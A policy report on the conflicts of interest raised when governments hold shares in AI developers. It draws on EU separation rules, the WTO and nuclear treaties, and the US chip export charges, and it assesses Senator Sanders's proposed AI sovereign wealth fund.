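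The Court struck down parts of the directive in *France v Commission* in March 1991 but upheld the separation. It reasoned that competition is undistorted only if companies have equal opportunities. A company that sells telephones and also approves its rivals' telephones has "an obvious advantage over its competitors", because it can decide at will which of their telephones reach the market.

*GB-Inno-BM*, decided that December, shows how the rule worked in practice. Belgium's state telephone company, RTT, ran the network, sold telephones, set the standards for them and approved other sellers' models. The retailer GB-Inno-BM sold cheap telephones that RTT had not approved, and RTT went to court to stop it from selling them without telling customers they were unapproved. RTT argued that nobody had shown any abuse, such as a biased refusal of approval. The Court replied that a member state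 could not give a company the power to set standards for its competitors and check that they complied, however the company used that power.

The Court let competitors challenge the structure itself, without having to prove that officials were biased. This is perhaps the most useful idea in the case law for anyone thinking about AI, because proving bias requires evidence of what officials were thinking, which a competitor would seldom find. The drawback is that the rule also condemns arrangements in which everyone behaved properly.

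Both cases concerned a company that regulated its own rivals. By the late 1990s, it was more common for a ministry to hold shares in a former monopoly while an official body regulated the market. The EU's 2002 Framework Directive required any member state that kept ownership or control of a telecommunications company to ensure "effective structural separation of the regulatory function from activities associated with ownership or control". Article 6 of the 2018 European Electronic Communications Code repeats this almost word for word, and the Code adds that regulators must not take instructions from other bodies when they apply it.

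The Commission enforces the Code. It can take a government to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines, and companies can invoke the rule in national courts. Often a warning is enough. In January 2011 the French government, which then owned about 27% of France Télécom, tried to install a commissioner at Arcep, the telecoms regulator, with the power to put items on its agenda. The Commission questioned whether Arcep would remain independent, and the French parliament dropped the plan.

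The Code mentions "ownership or control" and sets no minimum percentage. In practice it isn't confined to majority holdings, since France was well short of a majority in 2011. It is less certain whether the Code would cover a passive 5% stake. Read literally, it would, because a 5% shareholder still owns part of the company, but a court might hold that the rule covers only states that kept a serious interest in a former monopoly.

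EU energy law separates regulators from governments more strictly than it separates a state's own energy companies from each other. National energy regulators must be independent of both companies and governments. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its government had issued detailed regulations on matters that EU law reserves for the regulator. A state that owns both an electricity grid and a power producer could use the grid to keep competitors out, but EU law allows it to own both if they are controlled by "two separate public bodies", which may be two ministries.

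### Trade and nuclear treaties

The World Trade Organization's Reference Paper, a short set of telecommunications principles from 1996, requires regulators to be "separate from, and not accountable to" any supplier of basic telecommunications services. Their decisions must be impartial towards all market participants. The paper binds only WTO members that wrote it into their own commitments, as most governments in the 1997 telecommunications agreement did.

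This wording requires the regulator to be separate from the company, but does not clearly require it to be separate from the company's owner. A ministry that held 60% of a telephone operator and also licensed its competitors could claim to comply, so long as it did not answer to the operator. Its decisions would still have to be impartial, but bias is harder to prove than a shareholding. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that took effect in 2018, closes most of this gap. It forbids the regulator to "hold a financial interest" in a supplier, although other parts of the government may own shares.

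Only governments can enforce the Reference Paper, by bringing a dispute at the WTO, so a company that suspects bias must persuade its own government to act. The United States won such a case against Mexico in 2004, but the case concerned the prices and practices of Mexico's dominant operator, not the regulator's independence. Enforcement has weakened since December 2019, when the WTO's appeal body was left with too few members to hear cases. A government that loses can now often block the result by appealing.

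Nuclear law separates the regulator from bodies that promote the industry as well as those that own it. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". This covers a state-owned nuclear power company, but also an energy ministry that owns no reactors and merely wants more of them. The drafters evidently thought that enthusiasm for a technology could distort safety decisions as much as a financial interest could.

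AI policy has the same problem. Many governments want a strong national AI industry whether or not they own any of it, and a ministry with that mission might hesitate to delay the release of a leading model. Unlike a rule limited to shareholdings, one modelled on Article 8 would address this conflict, but it would also disqualify some of the ministries that know most about AI.

The Convention is binding, but it has no court and no penalties. Governments report on their own compliance and question one another at review meetings, normally every three years. A government can give vague answers to questions it dislikes. The obligation has more force within the EU, where a directive on nuclear safety requires regulators to be functionally separate from promoters and users of nuclear energy, and the Commission can take a member state to court for breaching it.

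### AI statutes

None of the best-known AI statutes requires a government that owns part of an AI developer to separate its shareholding from its regulatory work. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and the private bodies that certify high-risk systems must be independent of the companies they assess. But it has no counterpart to the telecommunications rule on states that keep ownership or control, and neither does California's 2025 law on frontier developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act makes one ministry responsible for promoting the industry and for much of its supervision. Dozens of other countries and American states have passed AI laws, and a less prominent one may contain such a rule.

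The telecommunications rule would not fill the gap, since selling access to an AI model does not normally make a company a telecommunications provider. The 1991 judgments could help if an EU country let a dominant, state-owned AI developer set the safety tests for its rivals' models. Those judgments rest on general treaty articles about competition, and the Court has since applied the same reasoning to a Greek motoring club that organised motorcycle races and had a say in whether others could hold them. The developer's rivals would have a strong case, but it would be much weaker if a ministry set the tests and merely owned shares in the developer.

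## The conflicts of interest that a government stake creates

A ministry that both tests AI models and owns shares in one developer has a conflict of interest, even if it treats every company fairly. How much the conflict matters depends mostly on how many of the developers the government partly owns and how much its officials have to use their judgment.

### What a conflict of interest is

The distinction between primary and secondary interests comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who drew it in a 1993 *New England Journal of Medicine* article about doctors' financial ties. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and income is a secondary but usually legitimate interest. Thompson locates the conflict in the conditions that tend to give the secondary interest too much influence, and he wanted rules to address those conditions rather than the doctor's motives.

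The philosopher Michael Davis puts more weight on judgment. He says a person has a conflict of interest if somebody relies on their judgment and they have an interest that tends to make it less reliable. Judgment here means the ability to decide certain questions better than a clerk with a rulebook could. An official who owns shares in an AI firm could easily have a conflict when deciding whether its model is too dangerous to release, but not when stamping a form whenever the right documents arrive. Davis applies the definition to organisations as well as individuals, so it can cover a government that owns shares.

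Both definitions are hard to apply to state shares. A doctor keeps the extra income, but the gains on a government's shares belong to the public, which the regulator is supposed to serve. I think whether those gains count as a secondary interest depends on who is deciding.

The legislature lets a safety regulator delay a model to prevent harm, not to protect the treasury's investments. The manager of a public wealth fund is primarily interested in good returns. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, describes a hypothetical meeting about a proposed delay, where such a manager points out what it would cost the fund. The manager would only be doing the job, but a conflict of interest arises if the official who decides on the delay also has to answer for the fund's results.

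A regulator whose government owns part of OpenAI has a conflict of interest even if it decides every case correctly. Bias is a fault in the decisions themselves, and it can arise without a government stake, for example if a regulator dislikes Anthropic for political reasons.

This conflict of interest also differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests, typically through lobbying or the prospect of well-paid jobs. Capture takes some effort from the companies, whereas a government can acquire a conflict of interest just by buying shares on the stock market.

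Governments also face clashes between two public duties, as when a regulator must protect people from a dangerous model but also let hospitals benefit from it. The choice may be hard, but both considerations are legitimate. If Congress told the regulator to weigh the fund's returns against safety, the conflict of interest would formally become a clash between duties, but that would not help anyone the model harmed.

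Most ethics law deals with officials' own money. A US criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, although it exempts the president. An official who owns OpenAI shares can sell them or pass the case to a colleague. Passing the case on doesn't work when the government is the shareholder, because every colleague also works for the government and nobody outside it can license exports. Officials get no dividends from the state's shares, so they have less to gain than if they owned shares themselves. But the state's financial interest affects the whole hierarchy, including the people who would normally discipline a biased official.

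### Favouritism and leniency

A government that owns part of a developer might favour that developer over its rivals. It might also treat developers too leniently, at the public's expense. Rivals will complain about favouritism, but they have much less reason to complain about leniency because they often benefit from it too, so leniency may be harder to detect.

Decisions about when to release models can create conflicts of interest for a government that owns shares in an AI firm. If the government held shares only in OpenAI, delaying an Anthropic model by a month would give OpenAI a month with less competition, and approving a risky OpenAI model on time would protect the government's investment. According to scenarica, Nat Purser, who advises on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, is concerned that a government might be less willing to enforce safety rules if doing so reduced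 the value of its holding. When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the company limited the model to around twenty vetted partners. The government owned no OpenAI shares, so the request cost it nothing as an investor.

Testing leaves even more to judgment. Testers choose which abilities to examine, how hard to try to bring them out, and what result counts as dangerous. To favor the state's own developer, they could spend an extra month testing a rival's model, which can look like diligence, or tell the state's developer in advance what they plan to look for. They might also set the danger threshold just high enough that every leading model passes, and an outsider without access to the models could hardly challenge it.

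An export decision can help one of the government's investments and hurt another. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, points out that American developers compete with the Chinese firms that buy Nvidia's chips. A licence to sell those chips would benefit a government with shares in Nvidia but might hurt one with shares in OpenAI. The controls exist to protect national security, which is unrelated to either effect, and leniency for the sake of an investment would mean allowing a dangerous sale because it was profitable.

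In competition cases, a government that owned part of an AI developer would have a reason to let it merge with another, since the merger may raise their profits by letting them charge more. A government with equal stakes in every developer would also have a reason to dislike price wars, which move money from companies it partly owns to their customers. scenarica argues that it would want to protect the leading developers from challengers, since a young company has no stake worth giving and may threaten the value of the stakes the government already has.

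Liability rules usually apply to every developer, so the main risk is leniency rather than favouritism. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and makes their producers liable for harm without proof of fault (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). A government that owned shares in developers would have a reason to weaken such a rule or cap the damages. It could still favour one company through the details, for example by applying a cap only to models released before a certain date.

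Procurement mainly raises the problem of favouritism, though the government has little direct financial motive for it. If an agency overpaid OpenAI by $100 million, a government with a 5% stake would recover only about $4 million through its shares. But the stake could still lead officials to choose the part-owned developer over an equally good bidder, or to keep buying from it when it would otherwise fail. Kalash therefore wants governments to rule out in advance any guarantee that public contracts will keep an unviable developer in business.

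Ownership could also make regulators harsher. In *When the State Joins the Cap Table*, Iqbal (2026) asks whether agencies would treat OpenAI more cautiously because taxpayers owned part of it, or more aggressively because people expect more of a publicly owned company. A regulator anxious to prove its independence might delay the release of a safe OpenAI model. That would also be a distortion, and definitions alone can't settle whether ownership makes regulators harsher or more lenient in practice.

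### Threats and gifts

A government can also use its regulatory power to obtain shares, as the United States did when it approved US Steel's sale in return for a golden share. The pressure can be less formal. In August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. About two weeks later Intel agreed to the deal that gave the government its shares. The timing doesn't prove that Trump made the demand to get the shares, but Intel's directors had to consider how the government might respond if they refused.

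The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, describes similar bargaining with other chipmakers. Trump threatened to withhold their subsidies and impose 100% tariffs on some imported chips, then backed off when they promised to invest and produce more in the United States. He did not get shares from these chipmakers, but the same method could work for shares.

Companies may also offer shares before anyone threatens them. Kalash calls a small public stake possible "political insurance", because it may cost a developer less than punitive regulation or an antitrust case. If OpenAI's shareholders saw a 50% chance of a rule that would cut the company's value by 10%, their expected loss would be 5% of its value, so they would break even by giving away a 5% stake that was certain to prevent the rule. Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025, so he can't originally have been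 responding to the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6, even though the Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer only days after that request.

Even a voluntary scheme could put pressure on companies that stayed out. If OpenAI and Google gave the government 5% each and Anthropic gave nothing, Anthropic would have reason to worry about its next safety review, even if nobody had threatened it.

### What the treasury would gain

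The government's financial interest in a developer is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose the developer earns an extra dollar of profit. If the tax rate on profits is t, the treasury collects t and the shareholders keep 1 − t. A state that owns a fraction s of the shares has a claim on that fraction of what remains, so in total the treasury receives

t + s(1 − t).

The US federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the treasury's share of each extra dollar of a firm's profit is 21 cents. A 5% stake adds 5% of the remaining 79 cents, which raises that share to 24.95 cents.

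| State's share | Treasury's part of each extra dollar of profit | Gain if $1 billion of profit moves to this developer from a rival the state does not own | Loss if a strict rule costs all developers $10 billion and the state has this share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 cents | $0 | $2.1 billion |
| 5% | 24.95 cents | $39.5 million | $2.495 billion |
| 50% | 60.5 cents | $395 million | $6.05 billion |

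If two developers pay the same tax rate, moving profit from one to the other leaves tax receipts unchanged, so the treasury gains only through its shares. If it owns the same percentage of both, it gains nothing, even when the stakes differ in dollar value, because it loses as much on one holding as it makes on the other.

A strict rule for the whole industry costs the treasury more if the government owns an equal stake in every developer than if it owns a stake in only one. In the table's example, a 5% stake in every developer adds $395 million to what the rule costs the treasury. If the government owned 5% of only one of five equally profitable developers, the stake would add $79 million. Altman's plan for equal stakes would therefore make leniency more tempting to the government.

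These figures assume that each company pays the full tax rate on its last dollar of profit and that the rest of that dollar reaches shareholders through dividends or a higher share price. A rise in the value of the government's shares counts as a gain even if the government doesn't sell them. The figures leave out state taxes and the taxes that private investors pay on dividends and capital gains. Including these would make the gain from a stake somewhat smaller.

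The tax assumption fails for OpenAI at the moment because the company is losing money. An extra dollar of income reduces its loss, so it owes no more tax this year. Suppose a ruling moved $1 billion of profit to OpenAI from Google, which does pay tax. The treasury would lose about $210 million in tax now and would recover it only if OpenAI later became profitable, when it would have a smaller past loss to deduct. A 5% stake in OpenAI would gain at most $50 million in value. In the short run, the treasury would do better if the ruling favoured Google.

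A delayed release needs a separate calculation, since investors react to it through the company's value. If a delay cut OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion by 2%, a 5% holder would lose

0.05 × 0.02 × $852 billion = $852 million.

The 2% figure is only an illustration. A short delay may just postpone some income, but a delay that lets a rival win the same customers could cost far more. The loss would also be unrealized unless the government sold its stake.

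### The comparison with taxation

A 5% stake adds less than 4 cents to the 21 cents of each dollar of profit that the state collects in tax, which strengthens the objection that the state already taxes these companies. If the delay in the example reduced OpenAI's value by lowering its expected profits, the treasury would also lose future tax worth about $4.5 billion today, more than five times its loss on the shares. The state would have to own about 27% of a developer for its shares to give it as large an interest in profits as the tax does.

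A uniform tax is neutral between companies, so the objection doesn't address the worry about favouritism, but it is much stronger against the worry about leniency. A government that can impose costly safety rules on an industry despite losing 21 cents of every dollar of profit the rules eliminate could probably also do so while losing 25.

The best reply is that politicians care more about credit than revenue. Nobody knows how much tax OpenAI will pay in 2032, and no minister will be blamed if a safety rule slightly reduces it. But anyone can look up the government's gain on Intel. According to Axios, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July, although chip shares in general had also done well.

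If the motive is political credit, the formula may understate the effect of small stakes, since a president can boast about a 1% stake in a successful company almost as easily as a 10% stake. But public attention also restrains favouritism. Journalists who follow the government's Intel shares are likely to notice favours for Intel, whereas few people would connect a weak safety rule with future tax receipts.

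scenarica draws a sharper contrast, arguing that a state that taxes a company wants it to earn, while a state that owns it wants it to grow, even into uses that the company has refused. This seems overstated, because growth also raises future tax. The purely financial effect of a 5% stake on leniency looks small, and the case against such a stake has to rest mainly on favouritism and politics.

### Charging for permission to export chips

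The US government already has a much more direct financial interest in some of its export licensing decisions. Nvidia needs a government licence to sell certain AI chips to China, and the government collects money from those sales.

The arrangement began with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The administration blocked its sale in April 2025, then agreed in August to allow it in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump said he wanted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to "pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong). The demand had no clear legal form. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). An official at the licensing agency told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences didn't mention the payment either. Nvidia later reported only about $60 million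 of H20 revenue under these licences, of which 15% would be $9 million.

In December 2025 Trump announced a 25% charge for the more powerful H200 and said the same approach would apply to chips from AMD, Intel and other companies. The government would then be Intel's licensing authority, one of its shareholders and the recipient of the charge.

Two measures in January 2026 put the new charge into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, began reviewing applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China must now pass through the United States, and a presidential proclamation imposes a 25% tariff on them when they arrive.

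The tariff exempts chips for most domestic uses. The law firm Gibson Dunn says that importers get no refund when they re-export the chips, and that chips sent to China from another foreign location don't qualify for the easier licence review. Nvidia therefore can't avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan to China.

The tariff on licensed chips gives the government a stronger incentive to grant licences than a small shareholding would. If half the price of a chip were profit, a 5% stake in Nvidia would earn the treasury about 2 cents for each dollar of sales. The tariff earns it up to 25 cents, depending on how close the chip's import value is to its final price. The government collects the tariff only if it grants the licence.

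Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A quarter of that would be $600 million, although the tariff may have raised less. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The tariff is probably raising little or nothing from Nvidia now, even though its rules appear to remain in force.

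It is hard to tell whether the money influenced the licences. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The department would presumably have approved more if it cared only about revenue. But the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

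AsiaOne reports that Trump relaxed the controls after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang. Diplomacy, lobbying and revenue all favoured approval, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. In response to the original deal, the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued that export decisions should rest on the best available security analysis and that making revenue a factor was a bad mistake. Even if revenue didn't drive the decision, the payment makes it harder for the government to show that it decided on security grounds.

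The legal position is unsettled, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold* (2026) sets out three doubts. Trump based the tariff on a 1962 law that lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. But the tariff falls mainly on chips that are about to leave the country, and they enter it only because the government requires a test there. The timing is also awkward, because Trump announced the charge about two weeks before the commerce secretary sent him the report that the law requires. The secretary sent it on 22 December 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

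A 2018 law on export controls forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government can argue that it is collecting an import tariff. That tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in America. Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, considers the arrangement plainly illegal. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, partly because no court seems to have interpreted the ban on fees. The fee ban looks like the government's biggest problem because "in connection with" is a broad phrase.

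No court appears to have ruled on the charge as of early December 2026. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January, but only for access to its records. Dong thinks many others could challenge the charge, including cloud providers and AI developers that compete with the Chinese buyers. The Congressional Research Service points out that the chipmakers have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. A developer that had given the government shares in the hope of gentler regulation would have a similar reason not to sue.

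## The argument that ownership helps the state to control AI firms

Senator Bernie Sanders sees government shares as a way to restrain AI companies, although they have so far looked like a threat to good regulation in this report. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would have the government own half of the largest AI companies. His argument has a respectable basis in economics, but it depends on the government having votes and board seats, which OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would probably not provide. The bill also weakens the argument by paying citizens more when AI companies become more valuable.

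### Why an owner might restrain a firm better

A developer knows far more about its models than any outside official, which makes it hard for a regulator to write rules against dangers it doesn't know about. The developer's staff watch a model for months during training, choose which tests to run and read the results first. The government's 30-day review is voluntary and starts when the model is nearly finished.

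An owner with enough votes could learn more and act earlier than a regulator. It could appoint directors who would hear about a risky project at the planning stage and could vote to cancel it or replace the chief executive. Rules rarely cover a company's internal decisions in this much detail. For example, no American law sets the number of security engineers a developer must employ, but a board can ask managers why there are so few.

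A public owner might also have better motives than a private one. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a developer $1 billion but do $3 billion of harm to the public. Private shareholders gain from the release if nobody makes them pay for the harm. Citizens who own half the company would gain $500 million but suffer the $3 billion of harm, so they would rather wait.

The idea that ownership can change how developers behave also has supporters outside the left. Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes Anthropic as proposing a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread its wealth.

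### When ownership matters in economic theory

Sappington and Stiglitz (1987), in *Privatization, Information and Incentives*, point out that public and private firms are run similarly from day to day. Managers make most decisions in both, rather than members of Congress or small shareholders. The difference is that a government can usually overrule the managers of its own company more easily than those of a private one.

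They first describe an ideal case in which ownership makes no difference. Let V(Q) be the value to the government of a quantity Q of some service, and C(Q) the cost of producing it. The government auctions the right to supply the service and promises to pay the winner exactly V(Q). The winner then earns

V(Q) − C(Q),

and chooses the quantity that makes this as large as possible, which is also the quantity the government would want. If at least two bidders expect the same costs and don't mind risk, they will bid away the whole expected profit. The government gets the best result without knowing anything about the costs, so owning the producer can't improve on it.

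Frontier AI is far from this ideal case, partly because a developer can't pay for all the damage it might do. Suppose extra tests would cost $200 million and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. They would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so they are worth doing. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, the tests save it only $50 million on average, and it has a financial reason to skip them. Sappington and Stiglitz make the same point about national defence, and add that the penalties for public officials are also limited, so public ownership doesn't remove the problem.

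The ideal case also requires the government to know in advance what it wants. Sappington and Stiglitz conclude that public provision is more likely to be best when a task is novel and complex and plans may have to change quickly. Frontier AI fits this description rather well. But they warn that officials can abuse the ability to intervene easily, and that managers who expect subsidies have less reason to control costs. They place regulation between private and public ownership because an expert regulator also makes it easier for the government to intervene.

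The theory therefore supports public ownership of AI developers only if the government finds it hard to intervene now, and the US government often doesn't. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models in an evening, and a White House request was enough to delay GPT-5.6. scenarica concludes that shares would give the government no new means of control, only an "appetite" for growth. That goes slightly too far, because these interventions only kept people from using finished models, whereas a board could change what the company trains next.

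### Who knows more

*The Welfare and Political Economy Dimensions of Private vs State Enterprise* (Cook and Fabella, 2001) summarises an argument that the economists Shapiro and Willig made in *Economic Rationales for the Scope of Privatization* (1990). They argued that, under certain conditions, a government can learn more about a company it owns than about a private one. They saw this as both an advantage and a danger, because it also gives officials more opportunity to pursue their own agendas.

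Suppose a minister wants an AI developer to build its data centres in marginal constituencies. If the company is private, its managers can exaggerate how much this would cost, and the minister can't easily check. State ownership makes checking easier, which is most useful when citizens can trust the government, but it also removes some of their protection against a minister who doesn't mean well. That danger is greater with an AI developer, because a self-interested official might care more about what its chatbot tells voters than about where it builds data centres.

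Jean-Jacques Laffont, a French economist, doubted that the state knows more about firms when it owns them. In *Comment on "Public versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig* (1994), he reports that France's finance ministry claimed to know less about certain companies after the state nationalised them. As private companies, they had to give the ministry information to justify their subsidies. Once they were state-owned, their directors had the political connections to bypass the ministry and go to the president.

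This is only one anecdote, and the ministry may have had its own reasons to complain. But it is relevant to AI because Altman pitched the government stake to Trump personally. The head of a part-owned developer who disliked a safety official's questions could take the matter to the White House, and being the government's business partner would give them a better claim to be heard there.

### What the Sanders bill would do

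The bill would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the government, which would then own half the company. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company as before. If the company later issued 10 shares to its employees, it would owe the government another 10. The tax would therefore recur whenever the company issued shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax.

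The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. It would apply even to developers that lose money. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, bases its estimate on current valuations. If $7 trillion is half the companies' value, they are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $2 trillion in June, so most of the fund would be shares in chipmakers, cloud businesses and other AI companies.

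A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with Senate confirmation, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party, and members could not own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving.

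Sanders's office says that the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. But shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would have to act mainly through the board. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. Half of all votes is usually a majority of those cast, so the commission could elect most or all of the board at an ordinary company. The fund would also receive half of every special class of shares, which would weaken founders who hold extra votes. If the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors belongs to such a class, the government might get half of that too.

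Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the break-up of mixed businesses, the Commerce Department would help update the definition of a large model, and the Labor Department would advise the new commission. The bill has no provisions on the officials who test models for dangerous abilities or license exports. They would keep their powers, but would have no duty to ignore the fund's interests and no protection from its commissioners.

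BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June as the last action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Sanders can reintroduce it once Democrats take control, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

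### What a shareholder learns

Shareholders don't learn much about a company's models just by owning shares. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder with a proper purpose can demand certain records, such as board minutes, but can't demand to test an unreleased model. Directors have much wider access, but they depend heavily on what managers choose to tell them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

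A regulator can have stronger rights to inspect a firm than a director has. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and they can look at equipment and records without waiting for a board meeting. Congress could give AI inspectors similar access to training runs and internal test results. These inspectors would probably learn more about safety than a director who also has to think about financing, hiring and sales.

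Directors would still have one advantage, because they take part in decisions before anyone writes them down. A director might hear that the company planned to build a dangerous model six months before an inspector found it on a server. Supporters can also reply that AI inspectors with these powers don't exist in the United States, so comparing Sanders's commission with an ideal regulator is unfair. This is a good argument for some public access to developers' plans, but a law could require companies to report those plans without the state taking any of their shares.

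The bill creates no channel for directors to pass what they learn to safety officials. The commission would have to publish an annual report on its activity in boardrooms, but the report would cover only "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, and another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Taken literally, these clauses would leave the report with nothing to cover. This is presumably a drafting mistake that Congress could easily fix.

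### What the yearly payments would do

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies aren't profitable.

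The payments would give citizens a reason to dislike strict safety policy. If a rule lowered the value of the whole fund by 10%, the yearly payout would fall by

0.05 × 0.10 × $7 trillion = $35 billion,

or about $100 per person. Delaying a single model would matter much less. If a delay took 2% off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the fund's half would lose $8.5 billion and the average American would lose about $1.25 a year. Voters would hardly notice that, but they might well notice $100.

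Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose money. According to the bill, Alaska's dividend, which inspired the proposal, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaskan politicians have campaigned on the size of the dividend, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a much larger one. Alaska's experience shows that voters pay attention to the size of their payments, though it doesn't show that they would oppose AI safety rules.

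The commissioners would have less reason to care about share prices, because their pay wouldn't depend on the fund's returns and the bill tells them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. scenarica worries that managing the fund for returns would become a duty that conflicts with safety, but solvency is a much weaker requirement than high returns, so the commission could approve a very expensive delay as long as the company survived. Pressure for higher returns would more likely come from the politicians who choose the commissioners and have to explain a smaller cheque to voters.

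Critics also expect the government to protect the companies. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that the plan would give the government an incentive to make sure they never fail. The bill partly addresses this by forbidding the use of the fund's money for bailouts. But Congress could still use other money, and might be tempted to if it had promised everyone a yearly payment.

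Owning shares in an AI developer gives a government more power to restrain it but slightly less reason to do so, which weakens the claim that a public owner has better motives. In the earlier example, the public suffers $3 billion of harm from the release whether or not it owns the company, and owning half adds a $500 million gain. That gain doesn't matter when the harm is this large, but it could change the decision in a closer case. Supporters can reply that private owners ignore the harm altogether, so a public owner with mixed motives is still an improvement. That is right if the alternative is no regulation, but a regulator without shares has a better motive than a public owner.

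### Votes instead of rules

American regulators usually have to justify their decisions. Before making a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal and considers public comments, and a court can strike down the final rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. A company that loses a licence can often demand a hearing. These procedures are slow, but they give a developer that suspects favouritism a way to challenge the regulator's decision.

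A boardroom vote has none of this. Directors meet in private and need not hear from the public before they stop a project. The bill requires the commission to publish every quarter how it voted its shares, but not why. It also protects the fund's directors, and any board action taken in line with the bill's goals, from "liability or challenge" for advancing those goals. Since the bill lists five broad goals without ranking them, a director could defend almost any vote. They could justify stopping a model as a way to protect workers' jobs, or releasing it as a way to keep the company solvent.

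Other shareholders would therefore lose much of the protection that company law normally gives them. A company might argue in court that the commission is a federal agency and must justify its votes like any other, but the bill provides no procedure for this.

Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". He has a point, because AI executives don't answer to voters and the government often gives no reasons for its own AI decisions. The Commerce Department didn't explain its order to Anthropic, and Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures. Senate confirmation and a public voting record would be an improvement, but they would be much weaker than a published decision that a court can review.

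The commission would also have trouble slowing the whole industry. The bill forbids it to use its votes in a way that co-ordinates, or has the effect of co-ordinating, the competitive conduct of rival companies. This sensibly protects against price-fixing, but if the commission's directors made OpenAI, Anthropic and Google delay their next models by six months, a court might well call that co-ordination. If they delayed only OpenAI's, its rivals could take its customers. A regulator can avoid this problem by applying one rule to every company.

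*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, warns of the opposite danger. It argues that government directors with identical instructions would vote alike at every company, whatever the bill says about co-ordination, and that companies could use these directors to lobby for barriers against newcomers. It overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal, since index funds own shares in many competing companies. But it is right that a shared safety policy would be hard to tell from an agreement not to compete.

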